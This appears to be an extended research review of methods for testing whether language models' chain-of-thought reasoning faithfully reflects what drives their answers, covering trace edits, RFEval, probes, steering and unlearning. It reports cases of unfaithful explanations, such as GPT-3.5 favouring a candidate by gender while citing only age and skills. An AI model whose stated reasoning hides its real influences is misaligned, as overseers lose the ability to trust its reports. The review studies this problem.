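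Given the edited trace, the model might also answer "take the job, but negotiate on pay first". This is arguably the best response to the edit, and the edit clearly caused it, but someone sorting the answers into yes and no would record no change.

### Inverting the first step

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, tested an agent built on GPT-4o with questions about general knowledge, science and mathematics. The procedure was:

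1. The agent answers a question, writing its reasoning in steps.
2. Another model rewrites the first step so that it contradicts the original.
3. The agent writes all the later steps again, followed by a new answer.
4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores the similarity of the two answers, S, from 0 to 1.

The faithfulness score is 1 − S. A case counts as a violation if S is above a threshold and the edit was strong enough that we would expect a change. Khanzadeh gives no value for either cut-off.

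| Questions | Mean similarity | Mean faithfulness | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.938 | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.970 | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematical logic | 0.671 | 0.329 | 20% |

Khanzadeh concludes that the reasoning on factual questions is "Reasoning Theater", and that the answers come from what the model learned in training.

One example shows why this doesn't follow. The edited first step denied that humans are changing the climate, and the agent's new answer was almost the same as its old one (similarity 0.97). It is unclear what else the agent should have written, since the denial might imply that the sun or volcanoes are responsible, or that nobody knows the cause. The agent also had good reason to reject the edit, because its memory held far better evidence than a single unsupported sentence.

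Khanzadeh reports that the agent often corrected the contradiction in a later step and went back to its usual answer, and calls this good for accuracy but "catastrophic" for faithfulness. But these corrections are explicit steps in the trace, so they may well have produced the answer. Khanzadeh doesn't report the share of unchanged answers that followed an explicit correction, which would be a more useful figure.

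Khanzadeh edited the first step to give the change the most room to affect what came after it, but this also gave the agent the most room to repair the damage. On general knowledge, longer traces went with more similar answers, which Khanzadeh suggests is because of repair. The study also had no baseline from pairs of unedited runs, so it is unclear whether a similarity of 0.97 is lower than usual.

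The amount of data behind the table is also unclear. The experiment's description mentions 500 queries, but the discussion covers 30 traces with a violation rate of 76.7% (23 of 30). The three rates in the table can't all come from those 30 traces. A rate that rounds to 96% needs at least 23 traces, one that rounds to 92% needs at least 12, and one that rounds to 20% needs at least 5, for a total of at least 40. If each category had 25 questions, science and general knowledge would differ by a single answer. The gap between those two and mathematics is probably real because it is so large.

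### Arguing against the model's own position

In a larger experiment, *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), each edit argues for a specific wrong answer, so researchers can check whether the model moves to it. The experiment uses 7,186 items in seven tasks, from writing code to reviewing papers. For each item, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for the wrong answer. Han and colleagues tested 12 open reasoning models by placing this argument at the start of the model's private reasoning, as if the model had written it, and letting the model continue.

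o3 then identified the "stance" of the reasoning, the explanation to the user (if there was one) and the final answer. A stance is one of a fixed set of positions, such as option A, B or C on a legal question, or positive or negative for a paper review. The set always includes "I don't know".

A response counts as faithful if it meets two requirements, stance consistency and causal influence. Stance consistency means that each part takes the same stance as the part before it or names the specific flaw that justifies a change. Both the unedited and the edited response must be consistent, and the inserted argument counts as the first part of the edited response. Causal influence means that the stance of the new reasoning or the new answer differs from that of its counterpart in the unedited response.

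Han and colleagues scored an item only if the inserted argument opposed the stance of the model's unedited reasoning. If the argument supported that stance, the answer should stay the same whether or not the model used the argument.

By these rules, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful. The table shows the results by task, averaged over the models.

| Task | Faithful | Items where the argument opposed the model |
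|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 24.2% | 63% |
| Mathematics | 28.1% | 87% |
| Questions on biomedical abstracts | 51.7% | 91% |
| Checking claims against tables | 57.9% | 75% |
| Paper review | 58.0% | 47% |
| Logic | 58.3% | 74% |
| Legal decisions | 70.2% | 75% |

In the paper review task, the model already agreed with the flawed argument more than half the time. Those items were excluded from the score, so it mostly covers papers the model had judged correctly.

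### What happens to a model that refutes the argument

Han and colleagues print the stances for one mathematics problem. A Nemotron model first found a minimum distance of 4, option A. The inserted argument was for a distance of 16, option C. The model responded that the problem required the distance, not its square, and returned to A in its reasoning, explanation and answer.

This response is consistent because the model named the flaw when it left C. But the new reasoning and answer both have the same stance as before, so there is no causal influence, and the response is unfaithful under the definitions. The table covers this and other possible responses by a model that consistently chose A before the edit.

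| Response to the argument for C | Consistent? | Causal influence? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts C and answers C | Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| Names the flaw at once and answers A | Yes | No | Unfaithful |
| Reasons towards A without mentioning the flaw | No | No | Unfaithful |
| Reasons towards C, then answers A without saying why | No | Yes | Unfaithful |
| Reasons towards C, names the flaw in its explanation and answers A | Yes | Yes | Faithful |

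A model therefore fails if it spots the error immediately, but passes if it follows the error for a while and corrects it later. On code and logic, the only stances are correct, incorrect and "I don't know", so a model that was right throughout its unedited response can pass only if it goes wrong or becomes unsure somewhere in the edited one.

Han and colleagues don't always apply the definitions this way. They give a legal answer by Magistral-Small as an example of "faithful self-correction", in which the model rejects an argument for C and settles on A. That answer can meet the definitions only if the model's unedited reasoning or answer was not A. They also describe missing influence in code and mathematics as cases where the reasoning may change but the answer does not, although their definition counts a change in the reasoning alone as influence.

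Missing influence, where the model kept its original position, accounts for 54% of the failures in mathematics and 51% in code, but only 19% to 25% in the other tasks. In an unknown share of these cases, the model openly refuted a bad argument. The overall figure of 49.7% therefore combines good error-checking with answers that contradict the model's own reasoning.

The same doubt applies to the effect of training. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses, lowered the share of faithful outputs from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. Han and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers does nothing to encourage coherent reasoning. But missing influence made up 69% of the failures of the MiMo model with both kinds of training, so reinforcement learning may instead have made the model harder to mislead.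 Reporting open refutations separately would help show which explanation is right.

The inserted arguments may also have been worse in the two tasks with the lowest scores. When graduate students checked a sample, they approved 95% to 100% of the arguments in five of the tasks, but only 75% in mathematics and 65% in code. These rates are rough because each is based on only 20 judgements. Still, an argument that is obviously flawed or leads to no particular answer is unlikely to change a model's answer.

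### Closed models

The test works badly on closed models because users usually can't write the start of the reply. Some developers also attach a digital signature to the private reasoning, which makes tampering detectable. Han and colleagues therefore put the flawed argument in an earlier assistant message and asked the model to continue. On mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 86.7% of the time and GPT-5.1 passed 13.3%.

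These scores are weak evidence of how either model uses its own reasoning. GPT-5.1 often treated the argument as the user's work and criticised it, which is a sensible response to someone else's mistake. That description is also hard to reconcile with the scores, which show causal influence in 97% of GPT-5.1's cases. A model that rejected the argument and returned to its own answer should have shown none. Han and colleagues rightly leave both models out of their main comparison.

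### Why the two tests disagree about mathematics

Khanzadeh's agent responded most to edits in mathematics, but mathematics has the second-lowest score in RFEval. This is partly because Khanzadeh required only a different answer. A muddled calculation that ends in a new number passes that test, but it fails RFEval's test if its parts contradict each other without explanation.

Scoring can't explain the whole difference. If 72% of the mathematics outputs failed and 54% of those failures came from missing influence, the model kept its original position in roughly 39% of all mathematics outputs, about twice Khanzadeh's violation rate for mathematics. The models and problems probably matter too. Han and colleagues used reasoning models, which often check their own work, and 719 of their 1,029 mathematics items were school word problems from GSM8K. Jia and Mu found that inserted errors rarely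 propagate on problems this easy. GPT-4o has no comparable training in long private reasoning, and Khanzadeh doesn't say how hard the mathematics questions were.

The tests also differ on everything outside mathematics. Khanzadeh's factual questions were ones the agent could easily answer, and inverting a step negated a claim without supplying an alternative. The flawed arguments in RFEval led to a definite alternative, such as option C, on questions where the model's initial answer may have been uncertain, which made switching much easier. The form of the answer could have added to this, since any change to a number makes it a different answer, while changing a sentence in a long explanation may barely lower its similarity score.

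Han and colleagues offer the related explanation that a model has to repair any error to finish a calculation or a program properly, whereas a legal question often has more than one defensible position. This fits their results, but Khanzadeh's experiment found the opposite ranking, which suggests that the kind of edit matters at least as much as the subject.

### Reducing the answer to a few positions

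Fixed stances make it possible to say whether an answer has changed, and people already use them for many decisions, such as when a court has to find for one side or a journal has to accept or reject a paper. The method assumes that every answer fits one of the positions and that the judge can tell which. In RFEval, the judge, o3, agreed closely with graduate students who labelled 1,035 parts of responses. It scored 0.952 out of 1 for agreement on stance and matched them 93.8% of the time on whether a response had named a flaw.

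Reducing an open-ended answer to a simple stance, such as positive or negative, can lose important information. If an edit to the reasoning turns an enthusiastic review into a lukewarm one, the stance is still positive. Similarly, "take the job, but negotiate on pay first" is recorded as a plain yes. Adding more positions, such as "yes, with conditions", would capture more detail, but someone would then have to decide which position the edited reasoning implies.

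### Measuring the effect of each concept

Another approach is to measure which considerations affect the answer, then check whether the model's explanation mentions them. This doesn't require knowing what the answer should be. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 to compare a man and a woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74% of runs, and still did in 70% after they swapped the candidates' genders. Its explanations cited age and skills but never gender, even though gender affected its choice.

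For their main experiments, Matton and colleagues had a second model list the concepts in each question and write new versions with one concept changed or removed. They collected 50 responses to each version. The effect of a concept C is the average KL divergence between the answers to the edited questions and the answers to the original:

effect(C) = (1/n) Σⱼ KL[P(answer | question with C changed to cⱼ) ‖ P(answer | original question)]

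Here c₁ to cₙ are the alternative values of the concept. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these effects and how often the explanations cite each concept. Because 50 responses give a noisy estimate, a statistical model pools information from similar concepts across questions.

On 30 medical exam questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. Each estimate has a 90% interval about 0.6 wide, so the ranking is uncertain. In one question about a cheerleader who collapsed, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it.

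The method assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same, which is often false. For example, making a job applicant 22 years old also rules out 20 years of experience. The method also assumes that similar concepts have effects of similar size, and it can miss a consideration when another supports the same answer, as closer family and a shorter commute do in the job example. Matton and colleagues report that the method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several concepts at once.

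In medicine, it can be unclear how an edit should affect the answer. The medical experiments removed clinical facts but did not alter them, because the researchers found it hard to judge what a small change should imply, such as a rise from 30 to 35 in a measure of heart function. Because the researchers edited the question and not the reasoning trace, the score measures whether explanations report the influences on an answer, not whether the written reasoning was one of those influences.

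Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, look for concepts inside the model. They use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activations into many features that each, ideally, stand for one concept. They run the model with and without written reasoning and find the features that are active in both runs at the point where it answers. Then they remove these shared features from the run without reasoning and measure the fall in the answer's probability:

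Δp = P(answer | all features) − P(answer | shared features removed)

Removing the same number of randomly chosen unshared features had almost no effect, so the shared ones matter to the answer. But the amount of overlap poorly predicted the size of the fall. A large fall was only 8% more likely when overlap was high than it was overall.

Wang and colleagues are too generous in treating a large fall in the answer's probability as evidence of faithfulness. They used only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, so the shared features may represent that answer, or the question that the model read in both runs. Removing them would lower the answer's probability even if the trace had contributed nothing. The method also needs a single answer whose probability can be measured, as in their four datasets, and a page of advice has no such answer.

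### Checking the answer against fixed evidence

Whether the evidence supports a model's answer may matter more than which answer it gives. *Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents* proposes measuring that support. Researchers keep the evidence fixed and compare how often it supports the final answer when the agent writes its reasoning, when it answers directly, and when they have edited the reasoning.

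This method works well when several answers are acceptable, because the evidence can support more than one recommendation. In the job example, the evidence might be an offer letter that shows a pay rise. If an edit makes the agent write that the pay is lower, and its answer repeats this false claim, the letter no longer supports the answer. The method requires evidence complete enough to settle which answers it supports, and a judge that can tell which ones those are. It can also miss the trace's influence when an edit moves the agent from one supported recommendation to another, because both count as supported.

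Removing evidence has a partly predictable effect, since an agent that no longer has grounds for a conclusion should usually hold back. *DataTrace* (2026) tests agents that look for the causes of faults in data systems. When an agent first opened a piece of key evidence, the experimenters replaced it with a notice that access was restricted. This changed the diagnosis in only 2 of the 17 cases in which the agent had originally found the right cause after inspecting at least half of the key evidence. The agent may have found the same information elsewhere, but the experiment didn't check this. It also didn't include repeated runs with the evidence left in place, so the two changes could be due to chance.

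*From Evidence to Action* (2026) found that agents may act when decisive evidence is missing, and that they react more when the person making the request contradicts the evidence. This behaviour is worrying whatever the agents' reasoning looked like. But the paper describes its results as being about observable support, not what the agents relied on internally.

### Writing down the expected effect before the test

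People can also write their own rule for what an edit should do before they see any answers. *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (Turk, 2026) did this for treatment advice on 224 cancer cases. The edits changed facts about the patient, not the model's reasoning. One edit changed a tumour from positive to negative for HER2, a protein that certain drugs target. Under the rule for that edit, a model scored 1 point for dropping all the HER2 drugs, half a point for dropping some or only hedging, and nothing for leaving them in.

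Such a rule only excludes some recommendations, so it allows several good answers and doesn't need to specify the best treatment. The six models averaged between 0.31 and 0.47 points, and none averaged more than 0.17 when the edit changed whether the patient had had surgery.

The main problem is then the quality of the rules and edits. Turk wrote the rules without an independent clinical review. The edits used automatic text replacement, which could delete an operation from one part of a patient's record while other parts still mentioned it. A model that didn't change its advice may have treated the omission as a clerical error. Medical professionals who checked 100 edited cases found 37 incoherent, including 29 of the 49 about surgery. The surgery scores were still low when Turk counted only the coherent surgery cases, but there were just 20 of them.

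Applying this method to reasoning traces would be harder, because people are poor at judging how models use them. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 people reasoning traces for school mathematics problems. For each of 50 questions, participants had to pick which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would change a particular later sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. In one trace, the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" and not on the sentence that had already stated the distance.

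These participants were predicting what a model would do, whereas Turk's rules describe what a good doctor would do, which people may be much better at judging. A model that breaks one of these rules has reasoned badly, but its answer may still depend on its trace.

Models can predict the effects of edits instead, and their predictions can be checked against the actual results. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, collected unexpected behaviour by language models and tested explanations of it by editing the prompts. Agents that could use tools for reading a model's internal activations predicted the results no better than agents that only read the transcript. A supervisor could use a good predictor to learn which edits change the output, but not whether they should change it.

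A researcher could ask several specialists which conclusions each edited step rules out, and keep only the edits on which they agree. The specialists' answers would provide an approximate standard for judging whether the model's output changed as it should. But the remaining tasks would be the least open-ended ones, because specialists would disagree most when the reasons are finely balanced.

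## Checking the measure against known or internal causes

A rule that specialists write in advance can show whether a model responded well to an edit, but not whether it relied on its trace. Checking that requires independent evidence of what the model relied on, which Lanham and colleagues lacked when they tested their edits in 2023. Others have since tried to get such evidence by giving a model a reason they chose or by intervening on its activations or weights.

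### Same answer, different reasons

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, altered copies of a language model so that they should give the same answer for different reasons. For example, they edited one copy to include the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher and another to include the false fact that she is a lawyer, so both should answer no to "Is Rihanna a singer?" The explanation that she is a researcher is faithful only to the first copy, so a good measure should score it higher for that copy than for the second.

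Diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which this happens:

D = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[F(faithful explanation i) > F(unfaithful explanation i)]

F is the measure under test and N is the number of pairs. The bracket equals 1 if F scores the faithful explanation higher and 0 otherwise. Suppose truncating the researcher explanation lowers the probability of "no" by 0.20 and truncating the lawyer explanation lowers it by 0.05. Early answering scores an explanation as more faithful when truncating it changes the output more, so it correctly scores the researcher explanation higher and the bracket equals 1 for this pair. A measure that picks at random should score 0.5.

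Four of the seven measures are the edits from 2023, which Zaman and Srivastava scored by the change in the answer's probability. Simulatability is how much better a second model predicts the answer when given the explanation. The counterfactual-edits test inserts a random word into the question, and an explanation fails if the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the word. CC-SHAP compares how much each word of the input contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. It works for explanations written before or after the answer, so it appears twice in the table. Each cell gives the result for Qwen2.5-7B and then for Gemma-2-9B.

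| Measure | Fact checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Simulatability | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| CC-SHAP (after the answer) | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
| CC-SHAP (before the answer) | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |
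| Early answering | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Filler | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Added mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrase | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that all seven measures often fail to beat chance. The paraphrase measure did best, with results above 0.5 in all eight cells, and the difference was statistically significant in five. Some results for the other measures are far from chance, but in opposite directions for different models. On fact checking, for example, the filler measure scored the faithful explanation higher in 82% of pairs with Qwen but only 28% with Gemma.

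### Why binary scores come out near zero

The results near zero are mostly due to ties. A binary measure records only whether the answer changed, so it usually gives both explanations in a pair the same score, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. Chance is therefore not 0.5 for such a measure.

Zaman and Srivastava also compared binary and continuous versions of the four trace edits on Qwen, and the continuous version did better in all 16 comparisons. On fact checking, early answering scored 0.03 in its binary version and 0.75 in its continuous version. Breaking the binary ties by coin toss would have raised 0.03 to at most 0.515, so the continuous version does seem to add information here. For paraphrase on the same task, coin tosses could have raised the binary score from 0.28 to as much as 0.64, which is higher than the continuous score of 0.56. The continuous score exceeds the coin-toss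 maximum in only 7 of the 16 comparisons. Continuous scores are still the better choice, but their advantage is smaller than the published gap suggests.

### Does the test know the real reason?

In their main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava put the new fact in the prompt, told the model to use it, and left it there when they edited the explanation. If the prompt already states that Rihanna is a researcher, deleting an explanation that repeats this removes nothing the model needs. The answer is overdetermined, so it may change least when the explanation is faithful.

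Some results for a larger model, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen, fit this account. On the counting task, paraphrase scored 0.94 and filler 0.08. Filler rates an explanation as more faithful when the answer's probability changes more, and paraphrase does so when it changes less. Both results would follow if the probability moved less whenever the explanation matched the prompt.

They also changed the model's weights instead of its prompt, using an editing method called MEMIT. On fact checking with Qwen, the two best results then fell, early answering from 0.75 to 0.48 and filler from 0.82 to 0.46. Both had therefore depended on whether the fact was stored in the prompt or the weights.

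Most of the explanations were also synthetic, written to match the edit rather than produced by the model under test. When the model wrote its own explanations, early answering scored 0.50 on fact checking and filler scored 0.48. Zaman and Srivastava defend the synthetic explanations partly by citing correlations of 0.90 to 0.99 between the results for synthetic and model-written explanations. But the fact-checking correlation is 0.90 only because counterfactual edits and simulatability score near zero in both sets of results. Without those two measures, the correlation is about −0.4.

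A further check was whether each altered model assigned a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. It nearly always did on fact checking, but in fewer than half of the pairs on analogies. The result of 0.94 for CC-SHAP comes from the analogy task, where it is doubtful that the explanations labelled faithful really were. Even a good result on this check is weak evidence when the fact is in the prompt, because a model will assign a high probability to repeated text whether or not it uses the fact.

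The trace edits also measure something different from what diagnosticity requires. A model that reads "Rihanna is a lawyer" has a reason to answer no, even if its prompt describes her as a researcher. Its answer could depend heavily on an explanation that misdescribes its original reason. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using these scores to measure faithfulness, but much weaker evidence about whether they detect causal influence.

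### Adding three-digit numbers

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University (2026) looked inside OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as it added three-digit numbers. They built 256 traces in a fixed format based on the model's own. The trace for 111 + 435 includes "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546." If the second 511 is changed to 611, the next result should become 641.

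The model wrote the implied number in 21.1% of cases at this step, and in 39.3% on average across five steps. The usual interpretation is that it rarely used the written 511. The table shows the results of other interventions at the same step.

| Intervention | Model wrote the implied number |
|---|---|
| Change the first 511 only | 9.4% |
| Change the second 511 only | 21.1% |
| Change both | 100% |
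| Change the second, with attention fixed as in unedited runs | 73.3% |
| Change the second, with attention fixed as in edited runs | 14.7% |

The first three rows are a clear case of duplicated information, because the model always followed the written number when the two copies of that number agreed.

The last two rows concern attention, which is how much each token draws on each earlier one. Kang and colleagues recorded attention patterns from 20 other sums and imposed them on the edited runs. Patterns from unedited sums kept the model from redirecting its attention in response to the edit, and it followed the new number in 73.3% of cases. Patterns from edited sums controlled for any disruption caused by using attention from another problem. The difference between the two results suggests that an edit makes the model draw on other parts of its context, which it may not have used in the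 unedited run.

This is close to the test that Halpern's definition requires, which changes the suspected cause while keeping a backup route as it was in the actual run. It is not exact because the patterns came from other sums. At one other step, imposing either kind of pattern made the model follow the edit less often than leaving its attention alone did, so the method can itself disrupt the model.

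The effect also depended on the layer. The researchers replaced the activations at the edited position in one layer at a time, instead of changing the text. Replacements in layers 5 to 19 usually led to the implied number, while earlier and later ones mostly left the original number in place. The researchers suggest that the early layers detect the inconsistency, and that by the late layers the next number is already determined. The same change of value can therefore make the step appear to affect the output or have no effect, depending on where the experimenter makes it.

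When they changed the 546 in another step, "541 + 5 = 546", the model restated the original sum about half the time. They take this to mean that it had already determined the answer independently of the trace. That goes too far, because "541 + 5" was still in the trace and the model could have added the numbers again.

Kang and colleagues also let the model continue freely after an edit. In 60 continuations they labelled by hand, the model openly corrected the error in 73.3% and followed it to a wrong answer in 3.3%, so counting unchanged answers would be misleading here too. They add that even a correct label for the new continuation would not show how the model used the trace before the edit.

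### Answers that exist before the trace

A model may have an answer before it writes any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tested for this with linear probes. These are simple classifiers, used here to predict the final answer from the model's activations just before the reasoning begins. Each score below is the probability that a probe ranks a random case with one answer above a random case with the other, so guessing would score 0.5.

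| Task | Range across five models |
|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 |
| Judging social situations | 0.993–0.998 |
| Judging sentences about sport | 0.808–0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 |

Reasoning improved accuracy most on logical deduction, where the probes did worst. This fits the idea that a model computes the answer in the trace when it can't easily do so beforehand. But a probe shows only that the activations contain information about the answer, and the model might never use that information.

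Steering tests whether it does. The experimenter adds a multiple of the probe's weights w to the activations x while the model writes:

x ← x + αw

The sign of α determines which answer the model is pushed towards, and its size determines how strong the push is. In Gemma-2 9B, stronger pushes changed the final answer more often. Of 69 steered responses to questions asking whether a sentence about sport was plausible, 34 gave true facts and then an answer that didn't follow from them. Another 31 gave false facts that supported the new answer, such as the claim that bicycle kicks are common in basketball.

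In the first group, the early answer seems to have bypassed the trace. In the second, it may have acted through the trace, and correcting the false fact might well have changed the answer back. In that case, a text edit would correctly show that the trace influenced the answer, but not that the answer came first and shaped the reasoning. Steering might instead have changed the model's beliefs about the sport, in which case the trace would accurately reflect a false belief. Very strong steering also makes responses incoherent, which limits the method's use.

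### Removing what a step says from the weights

In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) change the model rather than the text. They train the model to make one reasoning step less likely while limiting other changes to its behaviour, then ask the question again. According to Zaman and Srivastava's description of the method in their work on hints, the altered model must answer without a reasoning trace, and the original trace counts as faithful if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer.

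Across four models and four sets of multiple-choice questions, making a model unlearn key reasoning steps frequently changed its answer. The new traces written by the altered models also supported different answers. People often did not find the most influential steps plausible as explanations.

This method comes closer to testing faithfulness than a text edit does, because it checks whether the model uses the information in its trace when it answers directly. It can't show whether the model uses the written trace itself, because the model gives the tested answer without one. The method applies only to questions that the model answers the same way with and without a trace. This excludes problems that the model can solve only by writing out its working, although its answers to those problems may depend entirely on the trace. The pass rule also gives a longer trace more chances to count as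 faithful.

### Reasoning steps without words

Some experimental models reason in a fixed number of hidden states instead of text. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied two such designs, Coconut and CODI, each with six latent steps. They replaced one step with a vector of zeros, let the model continue and recorded how often its answer changed.

On GSM8K, the rate reached about 10–20% or more for several models, while on common-sense questions it mostly stayed below 10%. The rate also varied from step to step, often peaking in the middle. Because there is no text, the model can't spot a wrong number or copy a stated conclusion, which avoids two of the main problems with text edits. But a vector of zeros is extremely off-policy, and nobody can say what answer it implies, so the experiment most resembles deleting a sentence.

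They also measured how a change to one step affected the model's predictions at each later step. In models that reasoned in text, each step mostly influenced the next one, whereas latent steps often acted directly on much later ones. A step can therefore matter to the answer without having much effect on the step after it.

Their most useful result for other experiments concerns the readout. On yes-or-no questions for which repeated runs gave both answers, they tracked the probability of the less likely answer:

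S = min(P(yes), P(no))

Scoring the two answers in the model's usual answer format gave a low S from the first step, as if the answer were already fixed. Reading the same states through a separate probing prompt gave a much higher S, which dropped only at the last step. So the step at which a model's answer seems to become fixed can depend on how the experimenter measures it.

### Cutting the trace after the model has settled

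*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* depends on such a readout. The readout converts the activations at the end of each step into next-token probabilities, and the paper counts the model as committed once the correct answer's probability exceeds 0.3. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, this measure of commitment agreed with whether the trace had already stated the answer on only 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the flagged mismatches, the probability had stopped changing while the trace continued.

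If those later steps are idle, cutting the trace there should do little harm. Accuracy after a cut at a flagged step was 2.8 percentage points higher than after a cut one or two steps away, and 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step. But the rule for choosing where to cut picked the flagged step at which the correct answer was most probable. A cut there should give higher accuracy than a random cut, which may come before the model has worked anything out. The result shows that the text up to that point was often sufficient, but it doesn't show that the model had ignored everything after it.

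A second test kept the whole trace but replaced the flagged step with text of the same length from another trace. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. The paper concludes that models actively ignore these steps. However, replacing a random unflagged step lowered accuracy by only 2.1 points, so most single steps were dispensable, probably because the rest of the trace remained. On PrOntoQA's logic puzzles, replacing the flagged step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points. The cuts also did not help on competition mathematics or hard science questions, so the finding holds mainly for tasks with simple answers.

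The paper also removed the component of the activations that points towards the answer. In the most sensitive case, this changed whether the answer was correct for 11 of 20 questions. But some outputs had become repeated fragments of a word, so part of the effect is damage to the model's ability to write.

### Prompts designed to produce hidden influence

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* takes a different approach, comparing how much a model depends on its earlier steps with how much it should, given what the steps say. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, have a language model identify which earlier steps logically support each later one. They then split the dependence into D₂, the part that the supporting steps account for, and D₁, the extra part that comes from all other earlier steps:

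unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

To test the score, they added private information to the prompt and told the model it could use this information but must not mention receiving it. The information was either the model's own original answer, with a note that an expert considered it correct, or a list of subgoals from the original trace. They expected the answer to raise the score at the final step and the subgoals to raise it across the whole trace. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B.

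| Questions | Score | Original prompt | Private answer | Private subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Final step | 3.1% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| MATH | Whole trace | 17.7% | 17.2% | 18.9% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Final step | 5.5% | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Whole trace | 26.0% | 24.2% | 32.8% |

The score rises in the predicted part of the trace, which is encouraging. But the experiment doesn't establish that the model used the private information. The model had already reached the private answer without help, so it could have ignored the note and given the same answer.

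The score also measures dependence on earlier steps, which don't include a hint in the prompt. A model that copied the private answer might depend less on all its steps, and the ratio could rise simply because D₂ shrank. At the final step, the score was higher when the model was less certain of its answer, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80, so it may partly measure uncertainty. Liu and colleagues call for more direct tests of faithfulness.

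### Where the methods agree and where they differ

The methods agree most closely on duplicated information. GPT-4 recovered from far fewer errors when the same wrong number appeared twice. When Macar and colleagues deleted ideas from a trace and resampled it, the ideas came back. gpt-oss-20b always followed a change to the number 511 when both copies were changed to match. With any of these methods, an unchanged answer after a single edit is weak evidence that the reasoning had no effect.

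The findings also agree fairly well that the trace matters more when a model can't easily answer without it. Inserted errors propagated more often on harder tasks, probes predicted the answer less accurately before the model reasoned through logical deduction tasks, and zeroing a latent step did more harm on arithmetic than on common-sense questions. The commitment study is a possible exception because timing matched worst where reasoning helped most, but that correlation vanished when the researchers left out one planning benchmark.

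Text edits change answers more often than internal interventions in some cases and less often in others. In Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's lookup task, Qwen3-4B's answers followed text edits more often than internal ones, while gpt-oss-20b's answers followed the edit to its sum far more often once its attention was fixed. This may be because a wrong sum is easier to detect than a wrong made-up name. Since the direction of the difference varies, no single correction factor could turn a flip rate into a measure of how much a model ordinarily relies on its reasoning.

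Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the methods measuring different things. Suppose a model can work out the number of pens before it writes anything, but normally reads the 12 from its trace anyway and recalculates if that number looks wrong. All of the results below could be true of this model at once.

| Test | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Change 12 to 14 in the text | Still answers 17 | The model can recover from this edit |
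| Resample the first step | Writes 12 again every time | Writing the step doesn't shift the expected answer |
| Change 12 to 14 with attention fixed | Answers 19 | The ordinary route uses the written number |
| Probe the activations before the trace | Finds 17 | The answer is available early |
| Unlearn "3 × 4 = 12", then ask without a trace | Answer changes | The direct answer draws on the same knowledge |
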